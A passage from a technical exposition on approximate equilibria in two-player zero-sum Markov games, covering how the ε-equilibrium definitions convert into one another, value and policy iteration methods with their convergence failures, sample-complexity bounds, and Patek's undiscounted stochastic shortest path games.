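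The payoff of 4/7 is within 0.01 of V\* ≈ 0.5616, although the maximizer could gain almost ten times that much by deviating. The two players' mistakes nearly cancel. The maximizer plays action 1 too often, which the minimizer could exploit, but the minimizer also plays action 1 too often. The payoff can even equal V\* exactly, as it did for p = 0.438 against "always action 2", a pair with a gap of 0.438. A payoff close to V\* therefore does not imply that the policies are close to equilibrium.

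### Converting one definition into another

All the conversions follow from V(μ,ν) and V\* both lying between L and U. The payoff V(μ,ν) lies there because L and U are a minimum and a maximum over sets that include the current policies. The value V\* lies there because no guarantee exceeds it and no ceiling is below it.

Suppose first that the gap is at most ε. The gap is the sum of the two players' gains, which are both non-negative, so neither gain exceeds ε and the pair is an ε-equilibrium. The payoff is also within ε of V\*, since both lie in an interval of length at most ε.

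Conversely, in an ε-equilibrium each player can gain at most ε by deviating, so the gap is at most 2ε. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) state both conversions for matrix games in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, and the same proofs apply here state by state.

The factor of two is unavoidable. Consider a one-round game in which each player may press a button. The maximizer's button raises the payoff by 1, and the minimizer's lowers it by 1. If nobody presses, each player could gain 1, so the pair is a 1-equilibrium with a gap of 2. (The payoff is 0, which is exactly the value of the game.)

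From the bound of 2ε on the gap we could conclude only that the payoff of an ε-equilibrium is within 2ε of V\*. In fact it is within ε. Let μ\* be an equilibrium policy for the maximizer, which guarantees V\* against any opponent. Since the maximizer cannot gain more than ε by switching to it,

V(μ,ν) ≥ V(μ\*,ν) − ε ≥ V\* − ε.

Likewise, the minimizer cannot gain more than ε by switching to an equilibrium policy ν\*, so

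V(μ,ν) ≤ V(μ,ν\*) + ε ≤ V\* + ε.

If both losses are at most ε, the gap is at most 2ε, so the pair is a 2ε-equilibrium. Conversely, if both gains are at most ε, neither loss exceeds 2ε. A bound on only one loss does not guarantee an approximate equilibrium, because the other player's policy may be arbitrarily bad.

When the players' interests are not opposed, the payoff of an approximate equilibrium can be far from that of any exact equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small matrix game, as does the following game. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

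| | Player 2: α | Player 2: β |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 1, 1 | 101, 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

Player 1 always does better with a, and player 2's best reply to a is α, so the only equilibrium is (a,α), where each player gets a payoff of 1. At (b,β), each player gets 100. Player 1 can gain only 1 by deviating and player 2 can gain nothing, so (b,β) is a 1-equilibrium with payoffs 100 times the equilibrium payoffs.

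### Every state, one state or an average

Each of these quantities has one entry per state, so a definition must also specify the states where the bound applies. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) takes the largest gap over all states. *Policy Optimization for Markov Games*, Feng and colleagues, and Xiong and colleagues consider games with a fixed number of rounds that always begin in the same state, and bound the gap or the loss only at that state. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) averages the gap over a starting distribution ρ.

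Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) name two of these versions in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. They call a stationary pair an ε-stationary equilibrium if each player's average gain under the starting distribution is at most ε, and an ε-perfect equilibrium if each player's gain is at most ε at every state.

A bound that holds at every state is the strongest kind, but players who learn from experience may be unable to achieve it. If play always begins in the same state and never visits some other state, the players get no data about how to behave there. Zhang avoids this difficulty by assuming that the expected time to get from any state to any other is below some fixed limit, whatever stationary policies the players use.

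If the gap is at most ε at every state, so is its average under any ρ. In the other direction, suppose the average gap is at most ε and every state has positive starting probability. No state has a negative gap, so a single term of the average cannot exceed the whole:

ρ(s)·gap(s) ≤ Σ_{s′} ρ(s′)·gap(s′) ≤ ε.

Dividing by ρ(s) gives

**gap(s) ≤ ε/ρ(s) ≤ ε/ρ_min at every state s,**

where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state.

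Against a fixed stationary policy, a player has one policy that is a best response from every state. Averaging the gaps of the separate states therefore gives the same number as letting each player choose one deviation to improve the average.

The false equilibrium in the earlier example with an entrance state shows that the bound is sharp. Its gap is 0 at the entrance and 1 in the live state. If play starts in the live state with probability 0.01, the average gap is 0.01, and the bound for the live state is 0.01/0.01 = 1, which equals the gap there.

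The conversion gives a weak bound in games with many states. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, an average gap of 0.01 guarantees only that no state has a gap above 10. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 at every state in this way, we would need an average gap of 0.00001.

### Close in payoff, far in policy

The definitions so far all measure payoffs, so a pair of policies can satisfy every one of them for a small ε and still be unlike any exact equilibrium. This can happen even in a matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes that finding an ε-equilibrium is therefore not necessarily a step towards finding an exact one.

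| | Minimizer: column 1 | Minimizer: column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: row 1** | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Maximizer: row 2** | 0 | 1 |

The minimizer always does better with column 1, and the maximizer's only best reply is row 1, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, with value 0.01. If the maximizer plays row 2 instead, the minimizer cannot gain by deviating and the maximizer can gain only 0.01, so row 2 and column 1 form a 0.01-equilibrium. But the maximizer then never plays row 1, which it always plays in the exact equilibrium.

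In any one matrix game A, there is a limit to how far away an approximate equilibrium can be. Yang and colleagues use a result of Andrew Gilpin and coauthors that there is a number δ(A) > 0 for which

distance to the nearest equilibrium ≤ gap/δ(A).

The distance here is the Euclidean distance between lists of probabilities. In the example, a pair with gap 0.01 is at distance √2 ≈ 1.41 from the equilibrium, so δ(A) is at most about 0.007. If we replace the 0.01 in the matrix with a smaller positive number, δ(A) shrinks with it, so no single δ works for all games.

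If the gap tends to zero along a sequence of policy pairs, the pairs approach the set of equilibria. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) derives this for matrix games from compactness, and the argument carries over to stationary policies in a discounted Markov game. Suppose the gap tended to zero but the pairs stayed at least some distance d > 0 from every equilibrium. Since the set of stationary policies is compact, a subsequence of the pairs would converge. The gap is continuous, so it would be zero at the limit, and the limit would be an equilibrium. But the limit would also be at least d from every equilibrium, including itself, which is impossible.

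But the pairs need not converge to a single equilibrium. In the version of the running example where the maximizer has two identical copies of action 1, an algorithm could move probability back and forth between the copies forever while the gap stays at zero.

By contrast, policies close to an equilibrium always have payoffs close to the equilibrium's. According to a lemma in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), if a matrix game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a strategy's loss is at most the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of an equilibrium strategy.

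In a discounted game, small differences in policy can add up over the rounds. Suppose that in every state we can turn μ\* into μ by moving a probability of at most d from some actions to others, and let the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the maximizer uses μ for one round and μ\* afterwards, the expected total changes by at most d/(1−γ), because no total can exceed 1/(1−γ). If the maximizer uses μ in every round, these changes add up to at most

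(1 + γ + γ² + …) · d/(1−γ) = d/(1−γ)².

This bounds the loss of μ. For the maximizer's policy p = 1/2 in the running example, d is 0.0616 and the bound is 0.246, while the actual loss is 0.0616. The factor 1/(1−γ)² is 4 for γ = 1/2 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) describes a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, the ε-well-supported equilibrium, in which every action that a player uses with positive probability must earn within ε of the best one. Suppose a player uses, 1 per cent of the time, an action that earns 1 less than the best one. This lowers the player's average payoff by only 0.01, which is compatible with a 0.01-equilibrium, but a well-supported equilibrium would allow it only if ε were at least 1. Even this definition does not exclude the distant pair in the matrix above, because row 2 earns only 0.01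 less than row 1.

### How large is ε?

Whether a given ε is small depends on the range of possible payoffs. If each round's payoff is between 0 and 1, the discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). An ε of 0.1 is 5 per cent of this range when γ = 1/2, and 0.1 per cent when γ = 0.99. Once ε reaches 1/(1−γ), every pair of policies is an ε-equilibrium. The scale of the payoffs also matters, since multiplying them all by 10 multiplies every gain, loss and gap by 10.

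Rescaling all totals by 1−γ, as in the first section, makes games with different discount factors comparable. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang do this, but Zhang and colleagues don't. An ε on the unscaled totals corresponds to ε′ = (1−γ)ε on the rescaled ones. We can read ε′ as a gain per round, averaged with weights that favour early rounds. With γ = 0.99, a player who can gain 1 in total can gain an average of 0.01 per round.

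The choice of scale also changes how difficult a problem looks. Zhang and colleagues show that, with a suitable method for solving the estimated game, players can find an ε-equilibrium from a number of samples of order

|S||A||B| / ((1−γ)³ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states and |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions. They also prove that no method can improve on this order if it has to collect its samples before it learns the payoffs. Substituting ε = ε′/(1−γ) turns the expression into

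|S||A||B| / ((1−γ)ε′²).

With γ = 0.99, the discount-dependent factor is 1,000,000 in the first expression and 100 in the second, although both give the same number of samples.

The number of rounds we have to consider before cutting the game off, which we calculated earlier, depends on the scale in the same way. With γ = 0.99 and payoffs of at most 1, we need 917 rounds before the remaining ones contribute less than 0.01 to the unscaled total, but only 459 for the rescaled total.

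## How is an approximate equilibrium computed and checked?

Most methods start from a guess V at the state values, improve it, and use it to build a local matrix game in each state. Each player then plays an optimal strategy of the local game in every state. Applying the Shapley operator T once is enough to bound both the error in V and the exploitability of the resulting policies.

### How far is a guess from the true values?

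Only V\* satisfies TV = V. For any other guess, the largest difference between TV and V at any state is positive. We call this difference the residual and write e = ‖TV − V‖. Since T is a contraction with fixed point V\*,

‖V − V\*‖ ≤ ‖V − TV‖ + ‖TV − TV\*‖ ≤ e + γ‖V − V\*‖,

and therefore

**‖V − V\*‖ ≤ e/(1−γ).**

We can compute everything on the right side. In the running example with the guess V = 1/2, T gives 5/9, so the residual is 1/18 and the error is at most 1/9, or about 0.111. The actual error is 0.0616.

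### How good are the policies built from a guess?

Suppose V is within δ of V\* at every state, and let μ be a policy that comes within η of the maximizer's best guarantee in each local game G_s(V). Solving the local games exactly gives η = 0. Let L be the payoff that μ guarantees from each state in the full game. Against some stationary policy of the minimizer, μ yields exactly L from every state, so L = r + γPL, where r and P are the expected rewards and transition matrix under those two policies.

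In the local games, μ guarantees at least TV − η, so r + γPV ≥ TV − η. By the contraction property, TV ≥ V\* − γδ. Together these give

V\* − L ≤ γP(V − L) + γδ + η ≤ γP(V\* − L) + 2γδ + η.

Let x be the largest entry of V\* − L. Then x ≤ γx + 2γδ + η, so

**V\* − L ≤ (2γδ + η)/(1−γ).**

If the local games are solved exactly, the maximizer loses at most 2γδ/(1−γ). Solving them with error η adds at most η/(1−γ) to this loss. The same bounds hold for the minimizer, so with exact local solutions the duality gap is at most 4γδ/(1−γ).

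For V = 1/2, the local matrix of the running example has rows (1.25, 0) and (0, 1), and each player chooses action 1 with probability 4/9. By the bound, the gap is at most 4 × 0.0616 ≈ 0.246.

This bound requires δ, which we usually don't know. Replacing δ by e/(1−γ) introduces a second factor of 1/(1−γ), but we can avoid it by working with the residual directly. If μ is optimal in the local games, then r + γPV ≥ TV ≥ V − e for every ν. Subtracting V from V(μ,ν) = r + γPV(μ,ν) gives

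V(μ,ν) − V ≥ γP(V(μ,ν) − V) − e.

The smallest entry of V(μ,ν) − V is therefore at least −e/(1−γ). So μ guarantees at least V − e/(1−γ), ν keeps the payoff to at most V + e/(1−γ), and

**gap ≤ 2e/(1−γ).**

For V = 1/2, this is 2/9, or about 0.222. The improvement is much larger when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the direct bound is 200e, whereas the bound obtained through δ is 39,600e.

Zhang uses a version that applies to any pair of policies, however the players found them. If Δ is the pair's largest duality gap in any of the local games G_s(V), the gap in the full game is at most 2(Δ + e)/(1−γ). (The factor is 2/(1−γ)² in Zhang's paper, which rescales V by 1−γ but leaves the gap unscaled.)

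If we choose V to be the payoff of the pair, we get an approximate version of the one-action test. If a player cannot gain more than e by deviating once and then returning to the original policy, that player cannot gain more than e/(1−γ) by any deviation. If both players in the running example choose their actions by tossing a fair coin in every round, the maximizer gains 9/14 − 4/7 = 1/14 by using action 1 once. No policy can therefore gain the maximizer more than 1/7, and the best one gains 2/21.

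### The exact gap from two one-player problems

All these bounds can be much larger than the actual gap, but for a given pair of policies μ and ν we can compute the gap itself, U − L. The ceiling U is the optimal value of the decision process the maximizer faces when ν is fixed, and the guarantee L is the optimal value of the one the minimizer faces when μ is fixed.

Linear programming, which optimizes a linear function under linear constraints, can solve a decision process. Once ν is fixed, the constraints of Vrieze's minimization problem are linear, and the ceiling is the smallest U that satisfies them.

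In the running example with q = 4/9, the two constraints for the live state are U ≥ (4/9)(1 + U/2) and U ≥ 5/9. The first requires U ≥ 4/7, so the ceiling is 4/7. For the guarantee we reverse the inequalities and look for the largest L. With p = 4/9, they are L ≤ (4/9)(1 + L/2) and L ≤ 5/9, so L = 5/9. The exact gap is

4/7 − 5/9 = 1/63 ≈ 0.016,

about a fifteenth of the 0.246 that the first bound allowed.

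This calculation shows that V\* lies between 5/9 and 4/7 without using V\* itself. If all the numbers in the game and the policies are rational, the gap is rational too, even when the value of the game is irrational.

### Value iteration

Value iteration repeatedly replaces V with TV. Each iteration solves a matrix game in each state, which Krishnamurthy writes as a linear program. The program finds the maximizer's action probabilities x(a) and the largest number z such that the expected payoff against every column is at least z. For V = 1/2 in the running example, the constraints are 1.25p ≥ z and 1 − p ≥ z, and the solution is p = 4/9, z = 5/9.

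Starting from the guess 0, the method produces the following policies in the running example. Both players use the same probability.

| Guess V | Probability of action 1 | Ceiling U | Guarantee L | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 4/9 | 4/7 | 5/9 | 0.016 |
| 5/9 | 18/41 | 9/16 | 23/41 | 0.0015 |
| 23/41 | 82/187 | 41/73 | 105/187 | 0.00015 |

To find out in advance how many rounds are enough, let M be the largest payoff in absolute value. The guess 0 is wrong by at most M/(1−γ), and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. After k rounds, the gap of the resulting policies is therefore at most 4γᵏ⁺¹M/(1−γ)², which is no larger than ε if

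k + 1 ≥ ln(4M/((1−γ)²ε)) / ln(1/γ).

For M = 1 and ε = 0.01, ten rounds are enough when γ = 1/2, and 1,512 are enough when γ = 0.99. The number of rounds grows roughly like 1/(1−γ), but for a given γ, making ε ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of rounds.

In the running example, the error falls below 0.01 after only two rounds. Near V\*, a small change in V changes TV by only about 0.096 times as much. This factor is γ = ½ times the probability that play continues, 0.438². The error therefore shrinks about tenfold per round, while the general bound guarantees only that it halves.

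We can stop as soon as the residual is at most (1−γ)ε/2, which guarantees a gap of at most ε. Finding the residual takes no extra computation because it is the change that the next round makes. In the running example with ε = 0.01, we stop at V = 23/41, one round later than necessary.

### Hoffman and Karp's policy iteration

Value iteration treats V as the payoff from the next round on, but then moves the guess by only one round. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp proposed in 1966 to work out what the new policy is worth in the full game. Each round has two steps:

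1. The maximizer takes a policy μ that is optimal in the local games built from V.
2. We solve the minimizer's decision process against μ, and the resulting guarantee becomes the new V.

From the second round on, V is the value that the maximizer's previous policy guarantees. That policy still guarantees V in the local games, so the best local strategies guarantee TV ≥ V. The new policy μ uses these strategies, so r + γPV ≥ TV ≥ V against every ν, and repeated substitution shows that μ guarantees at least TV. The guesses therefore rise towards V\*, and each round gets at least as close to V\* as a round of value iteration from the same V would.

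It can come much closer. Suppose every outcome of the running example leads to another round, and γ = 0.99. The value is then 50, and a fair coin in every round is optimal. Starting from 0, Hoffman and Karp's method finds this policy and its exact value in the first iteration, while value iteration needs 848 iterations to bring its error below 0.01.

In the original running example, the two methods produce the same guesses. The minimizer's best response to each policy in the table is action 2, which ends the game immediately, so looking more than one round ahead changes nothing. The example also shows that the method may never finish, because every guess is a rational number and the value is irrational, so no guess ever equals it. Policy iteration for a single player stops after finitely many rounds because it chooses among finitely many deterministic policies.

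Hoffman and Karp's method takes a lot of computation because it solves a decision process in every iteration. Winnicki and Srikant cite a 2013 result that the number of decision processes it has to solve may grow at least in proportion to 1/(1−γ). A compromise is to let the minimizer respond optimally for only m rounds, then use the old value estimate as the payoff for the rest of the game. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, 2015) uses this generalized policy iteration to treat several methods together. With m = 1 it is value iteration, and as m grows it approaches Hoffman and Karp's method.

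### A cheaper method that can go in circles

In 1969, M. A. Pollatschek and B. Avi-Itzhak proposed a method that avoids solving the decision processes. Both players take optimal strategies from the local games, and the payoff of this pair of strategies becomes the new guess. Computing this payoff only requires solving the linear system V = r + γPV.

This is Newton's method for the equation TV − V = 0. Near a guess V where the local solutions are unique, T behaves like the linear map r + γPV with the policies held fixed. Each step solves the equation with that linear map in place of T, and the next step starts from the answer. In the running example, two steps from the guess 0 give 4/7 and then 260/463, with errors of about 0.01 and 0.000002.

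But J. van der Wal showed in 1978 that the method does not always converge. It cycles in the following game, which has γ = 3/4 and one nonterminal state.

| | Minimizer: action 1 | Minimizer: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximizer: action 1** | payoff 3, play stays | payoff 6, play stays with probability 1/3 and otherwise ends |
| **Maximizer: action 2** | payoff 2, play stays | payoff 1, play stays |

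If V is the current guess of the game's value, the local matrix has rows (3 + ¾V, 6 + ¼V) and (2 + ¾V, 1 + ¾V). At V = 0, both players choose action 1, and playing that pair forever is worth 3/(1−¾) = 12, which becomes the next guess. At V = 12, the rows are (12, 9) and (11, 10), so both choose action 2, which gives 1/(1−¾) = 4. At V = 4, the rows are (6, 7) and (5, 4), so both choose action 1 again and the guess returns to 12. The guesses therefore alternate between 12 and 4 and never reach the game's value of 8, which is attained when the maximizer plays action 1 and the minimizer plays action 2.

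Kinks in T cause the trouble. T equals 3 + ¾V up to V = 6, then 6 + ¼V up to V = 10, and 1 + ¾V after that. Newton's method extends the line at its current guess and overshoots the middle piece, which contains the solution. Value iteration takes small steps and converges. Starting from 0, it produces 3, 5.25, 6.94 and 7.73. Hoffman and Karp's method reaches the solution, 8, in one round, because the minimizer's best response to action 1 is action 2.

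Winnicki and Srikant review attempts to repair the method. Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed a modified version in 1991, but their proof assumed that the norm of the residual is smooth, which is generally false because of the kinks. A 2021 method by Dimitri Bertsekas converges but must store more numbers. In *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games* (2016), Pérolat, Piot and colleagues applied quasi-Newton steps, which approximate Newton's, to games learned from data. In experiments on randomly generated games, these steps made the algorithms more stable and improved their performance.

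Winnicki and Srikant's own repair, published in 2023, is lookahead. Before the players choose their policies, the method applies T to the guess H−1 times. The players then take optimal strategies of the local games built from the result, and the method follows that pair of policies for m rounds to obtain the next guess. They prove that the guesses converge to V\* at a geometric rate if

γ^(H−1) + 2(1 + γᵐ)γ^(H−1)/(1−γ) < 1.

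In the game above, H = 3 is enough to stop the cycling if the method evaluates each pair exactly. From 12, two applications of T give 10 and then 8.5, which lies on the middle piece, so the next guess is 8. Even with m infinite, the condition requires larger values, H = 9 for γ = 3/4 and H = 529 for γ = 0.99.

With that much lookahead, most of the guaranteed progress comes from value iteration. H rounds of value iteration multiply the error by at most γᴴ, and the factor that Winnicki and Srikant prove for one round of their method is always larger, so their theorem shows that the method converges but not that it is faster than value iteration. The reasons to expect it to be faster are practical. Van der Wal found that the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak was faster than value iteration when it worked, and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already use lookahead.

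### Linear programming when one player controls the transitions

We can write any discounted game as a single optimization problem. The maximizer chooses a policy μ and a list V to maximize the sum of V's entries, with each V(s) at most what μ secures in the local game at s. This is the counterpart of the minimization problem in Vrieze's existence proof. Krishnamurthy notes that the maximizer's problem is not a linear program, because its constraints multiply the probabilities in μ by the unknown entries of V.

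These products disappear if the minimizer alone controls the transitions. The constraints are then

V(s) ≤ Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,b) V(s′) for every state s and action b,

which are linear in μ and V together. In Raghavan's two-state game from the existence section, let x and y be the probabilities of the maximizer's action 1 in states 1 and 2. The program is to maximize V₁ + V₂ subject to

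- V₁ ≤ 7 − 4x + V₁/2 and V₁ ≤ 4x + V₂/2;
- V₂ ≤ 4y + V₁/2 and V₂ ≤ 5 − 4y + V₂/2.

At the solution, all four constraints hold with equality, with x = 15/16, y = 9/16, V₁ = 13/2 and V₂ = 11/2.

The minimizer's policy comes from the dual of the linear program, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual's variables are the discounted numbers of times the minimizer uses each action in each state, added up over one play starting from each state. In the example, all four numbers are 1, so the minimizer chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states. Against these frequencies, either action of the maximizer earns 7 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, for a total of 12, which equals V₁ + V₂.

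### How errors accumulate

In large games, the computer cannot store a separate value for every state and has to fit an approximate function instead, so every round adds an error. Perolat and colleagues studied generalized policy iteration with an error of at most ε in each evaluation and at most ε′ in each solution of the local games. They proved that in the long run the maximizer's loss is at most

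**(2γε + ε′)/(1−γ)².**

For value iteration with ε′ = 0, this bound follows from the earlier ones. An error of ε per round can add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ) in the guess, and using a policy built from that guess multiplies the error by up to 2γ/(1−γ). With γ = 1/2, the bound is 4ε + 4ε′. With γ = 0.99, it is 19,800ε + 10,000ε′, so an evaluation error of 0.001 per round adds 19.8 to the bound, while the total discounted payoff is at most 100 if each payoff is between 0 and 1.

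The bound above assumes small errors at every state, but methods that fit a function to data usually control only the average error. Perolat and colleagues also prove a bound for average errors, with a coefficient that compares the states in the data with the states the players could reach. The coefficient is large and the bound is weak if some pair of policies often leads to states that are rare in the data. They tested a method of this kind on Alesia, a game where two players with limited budgets bet each turn on the direction a token moves.

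One of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) in the loss bound comes from playing the final policy forever. Each policy in value iteration is a good choice for the current round if the previous guess is the value of the game from the next round on. So the maximizer can play the newest policy first, then the one from the iteration before, and so on backwards. With each iteration, the difference between the guess and the value this sequence guarantees shrinks by a factor of γ and then grows by at most ε, so it stays below ε/(1−γ) in the long run. The guess is also within ε/(1−γ) of V\*, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 200ε, compared with 19,800ε for playing the final policy forever.

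Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies…*, extended several such algorithms from decision processes to games and proved bounds with a better dependence on γ. The non-stationary algorithms also did better than the stationary ones on randomly generated games. Algorithms that made errors in computing a best response did worse than those that made errors in fitting a function, even where their theoretical bounds were more favourable in other respects.

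### How many samples does an ε-equilibrium need?

Players who don't know the transition probabilities have to estimate them. If a simulator can draw the next state for any state and pair of actions, Zhang and colleagues' method from the previous section finds an ε-equilibrium by estimating the whole game from about SAB/((1−γ)³ε²) draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here S, A and B are the numbers of states, maximizer's actions and minimizer's actions.

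For players who know the payoffs when they collect their samples, Zhang and colleagues give the lower bound

S(A+B)/((1−γ)³ε²).

The ε² arises because similar games are hard to tell apart. In matching pennies, raising one of the payoffs of 1 to 1 + d changes the value from 0 to d/(4+d), and detecting a small difference of d in an average takes about 1/d² observations. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) uses two games of this kind to prove that learners who only watch experts play also need at least on the order of 1/ε² records.

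One bound grows with AB and the other with A + B. If each player has ten actions, AB is 100 and A + B is 20. Estimating the full game requires data on every pair of actions, but a player mainly needs to know how well each of their own actions does against the opponent.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) uses this in games with H rounds. Its algorithm, Q-FTRL, tries each player's actions separately, while the opponent's current policy supplies the other action. Up to logarithmic factors, H³/ε² samples are enough for each combination of round, state and single-player action, or H⁴S(A+B)/ε² in total. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call Q-FTRL minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can reduce the worst-case number of samples by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

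We can transfer the result to discounted games by cutting them off after H rounds. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) calls it folklore that an approximate equilibrium of a long enough finite game is also an approximate, non-stationary equilibrium of the discounted game. Since H only has to be of order 1/(1−γ), up to logarithms, this gives

S(A+B)/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

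The cut-off method's bound avoids the product AB but has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ), and the method's policies depend on the round. Its bound is better than that of Zhang and colleagues only if AB/(A+B) is larger than 1/(1−γ). For 100 states, ten actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 200 million samples, estimating the full game takes 1 billion, and the cut-off method takes 2 billion, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

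These counts describe the worst case. Mou, Khamaru and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal variance-reduced stochastic approximation in Banach spaces*, study how to find the fixed point of any contraction from noisy evaluations, with zero-sum Markov games as one application. Their bounds on the residual and the error depend on how noisy the evaluations are near the solution of the particular problem, so a game with little noise there needs fewer samples than the worst case.

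### Learning by playing

Without a simulator, the players get data only about the states they reach. Theory for this setting mostly concerns games that restart after H rounds. Feng and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which doesn't estimate the transition probabilities, finds an ε-equilibrium after about H³SAB/ε² such episodes. The lower bound is H³S(A+B)/ε². V-learning needs about H⁵S(A+B)/ε² episodes, which improves the dependence on the number of actions but worsens the dependence on H. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that matches the sample count of Nash-VI, a method that estimates the whole game, without storing on the order of S²ABH numbers as Nash-VI does.

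Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, let each player keep a probability distribution over possible games. Before every episode, the player draws one game from this distribution and plays an equilibrium policy of that game. Compared with the equilibrium value, the maximizer's expected total shortfall over K episodes is at most

37HS√(ABKH log(SABKH)),

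whatever learning algorithm the minimizer uses. The average shortfall per episode therefore falls like 1/√K, and falls below ε after about H³S²AB/ε² episodes. When both players use the method, a small shortfall does not show that they are close to equilibrium, because their mistakes may cancel out.

A learning method's output can be awkward to use. Feng and colleagues' algorithm changes the players' policies during training, and its guarantee applies to a mixture of them. To play the mixture, a player draws a past episode at random and uses its policy for one round. The player then looks up the earlier visits to the same state with the same pair of actions, picks one at random, and continues with the policy from that episode. Averaging the policies state by state would be simpler, but the average can be worse than any of the policies in it, as in the left-right game.

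Last-iterate convergence is the stronger guarantee that the players' current policies approach an equilibrium. Proofs for players who know the game have existed for some years. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) cites one from 2023 for two-player games, which adds an entropy term to keep the policies from oscillating.

The problem is harder if each player sees only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs. For discounted games in this setting, the best bounds before 2026 were of order t^(−1/8) after t rounds for methods that train in stages. For a method whose policies satisfy the bound in every round, the best was slightly weaker than t^(−1/9). Zhang improved this to t^(−1/4) in October 2026. Up to logarithms, the duality gap at every state is at most of order

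(A+B)(L+1)^(1/4) / ((1−γ)^(9/4)(t+1)^(1/4)),

where L is the limit that Zhang assumes on the expected time to get from any state to any other. The bound holds for all rounds at once with high probability.

The local games are hard to learn because they change while the players are learning them. Zhang's algorithm keeps the guess V fixed until play has visited every state at least once, then changes it only slightly. Meanwhile, it updates a running average more quickly to estimate what the next guess should be. The algorithm also pushes every action's probability away from zero, and it relaxes this push more slowly while the guess is far from the running average.

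Solving the bound for t shows that an ε-equilibrium takes on the order of (A+B)⁴(L+1)/((1−γ)⁹ε⁴) rounds. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000, while the number of samples needed from a simulator grows by a factor of 100. Much of this difference is due to the players' limited information. Côme Fiegel and coauthors proved in 2025 that players who learn independently in this way cannot converge faster than t^(−1/4) in mean square, even in matrix games. Zhang notes that faster rates are possible in matrix games if the players can see each other's actions.

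The assumption about L excludes games that end. In the running example, play never returns from the ended state to the live one, so no finite L exists. Restarting play after every ending would make L finite but would also change the game, because the players would then care about payoffs after the restart.

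## What did Patek show about games without discounting?

Discounting keeps every total payoff finite and makes the Shapley operator T a contraction. Without it, the payoffs of an endless game can add up to infinity, and T can have many fixed points. In *Stochastic shortest path games*, an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Dimitri Bertsekas, Patek (1997) studied undiscounted games with a terminal state, where play stops and payments end. In a paper with the same title, Patek and Bertsekas (1999) proved that these games still have equilibria in stationary policies if the minimizer can always end the game and endless play gives the minimizer an infinite loss.

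### From shortest paths to games

A shortest path problem asks for the lowest-cost route from each node of a network to a destination, where some steps may have negative costs. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give the usual assumptions that a path leads from every node to the destination and that every cycle has a positive total cost. Repeating a cycle forever then has infinite cost, so it is never worthwhile.

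In the stochastic version, a decision determines only the probability of moving to each possible next node. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace this problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. The state is the positions of the pursuer and the target, and the problem ends when the pursuer catches the target.

A stochastic shortest path game adds an opponent, such as a target that tries to escape. The minimizer tries to reach the terminal state at the lowest expected cost, and the maximizer tries to make that cost as high as possible. The minimizer's cost is the maximizer's payoff, so this is a zero-sum Markov game with γ = 1. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (Yu, 2014) uses μ for the minimizer's policy and ν for the maximizer's. Here, as earlier, μ is the maximizer's policy and ν is the minimizer's.

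Patek and Bertsekas were the first to analyse undiscounted games with finitely many states, compact action sets and costs that need not be positive. A game with finitely many actions fits this description if we treat each mixed strategy as a single action. Each player would then see the probabilities the other used in the past, whereas in the original game they see only the actions. Yu shows that this does not change the equilibrium, because a player facing a stationary policy does just as well without using the past.

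### Two conditions on endless play

For a pair of stationary policies, the total is now

V(μ,ν) = r + Pr + P²r + …,

where r and P cover only the live states. If the game ends with probability 1 from every state, Pᵗ shrinks to zero and the sum is (I − P)⁻¹r. Otherwise the sum may be infinite or may never settle. If the minimizer alternately pays 1 and gets it back, for example, the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Yu uses the lower limit of the expected running totals, which is 0 in this case.

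Patek and Bertsekas call a pair of policies prolonging if, from some starting state, there is a positive probability that the game never ends. They make two assumptions:

- The minimizer has a policy that ends the game with probability 1 from every state, whatever the maximizer does. They call such a policy proper.
- Under every prolonging pair, the minimizer's expected total payment is infinite from at least one starting state.

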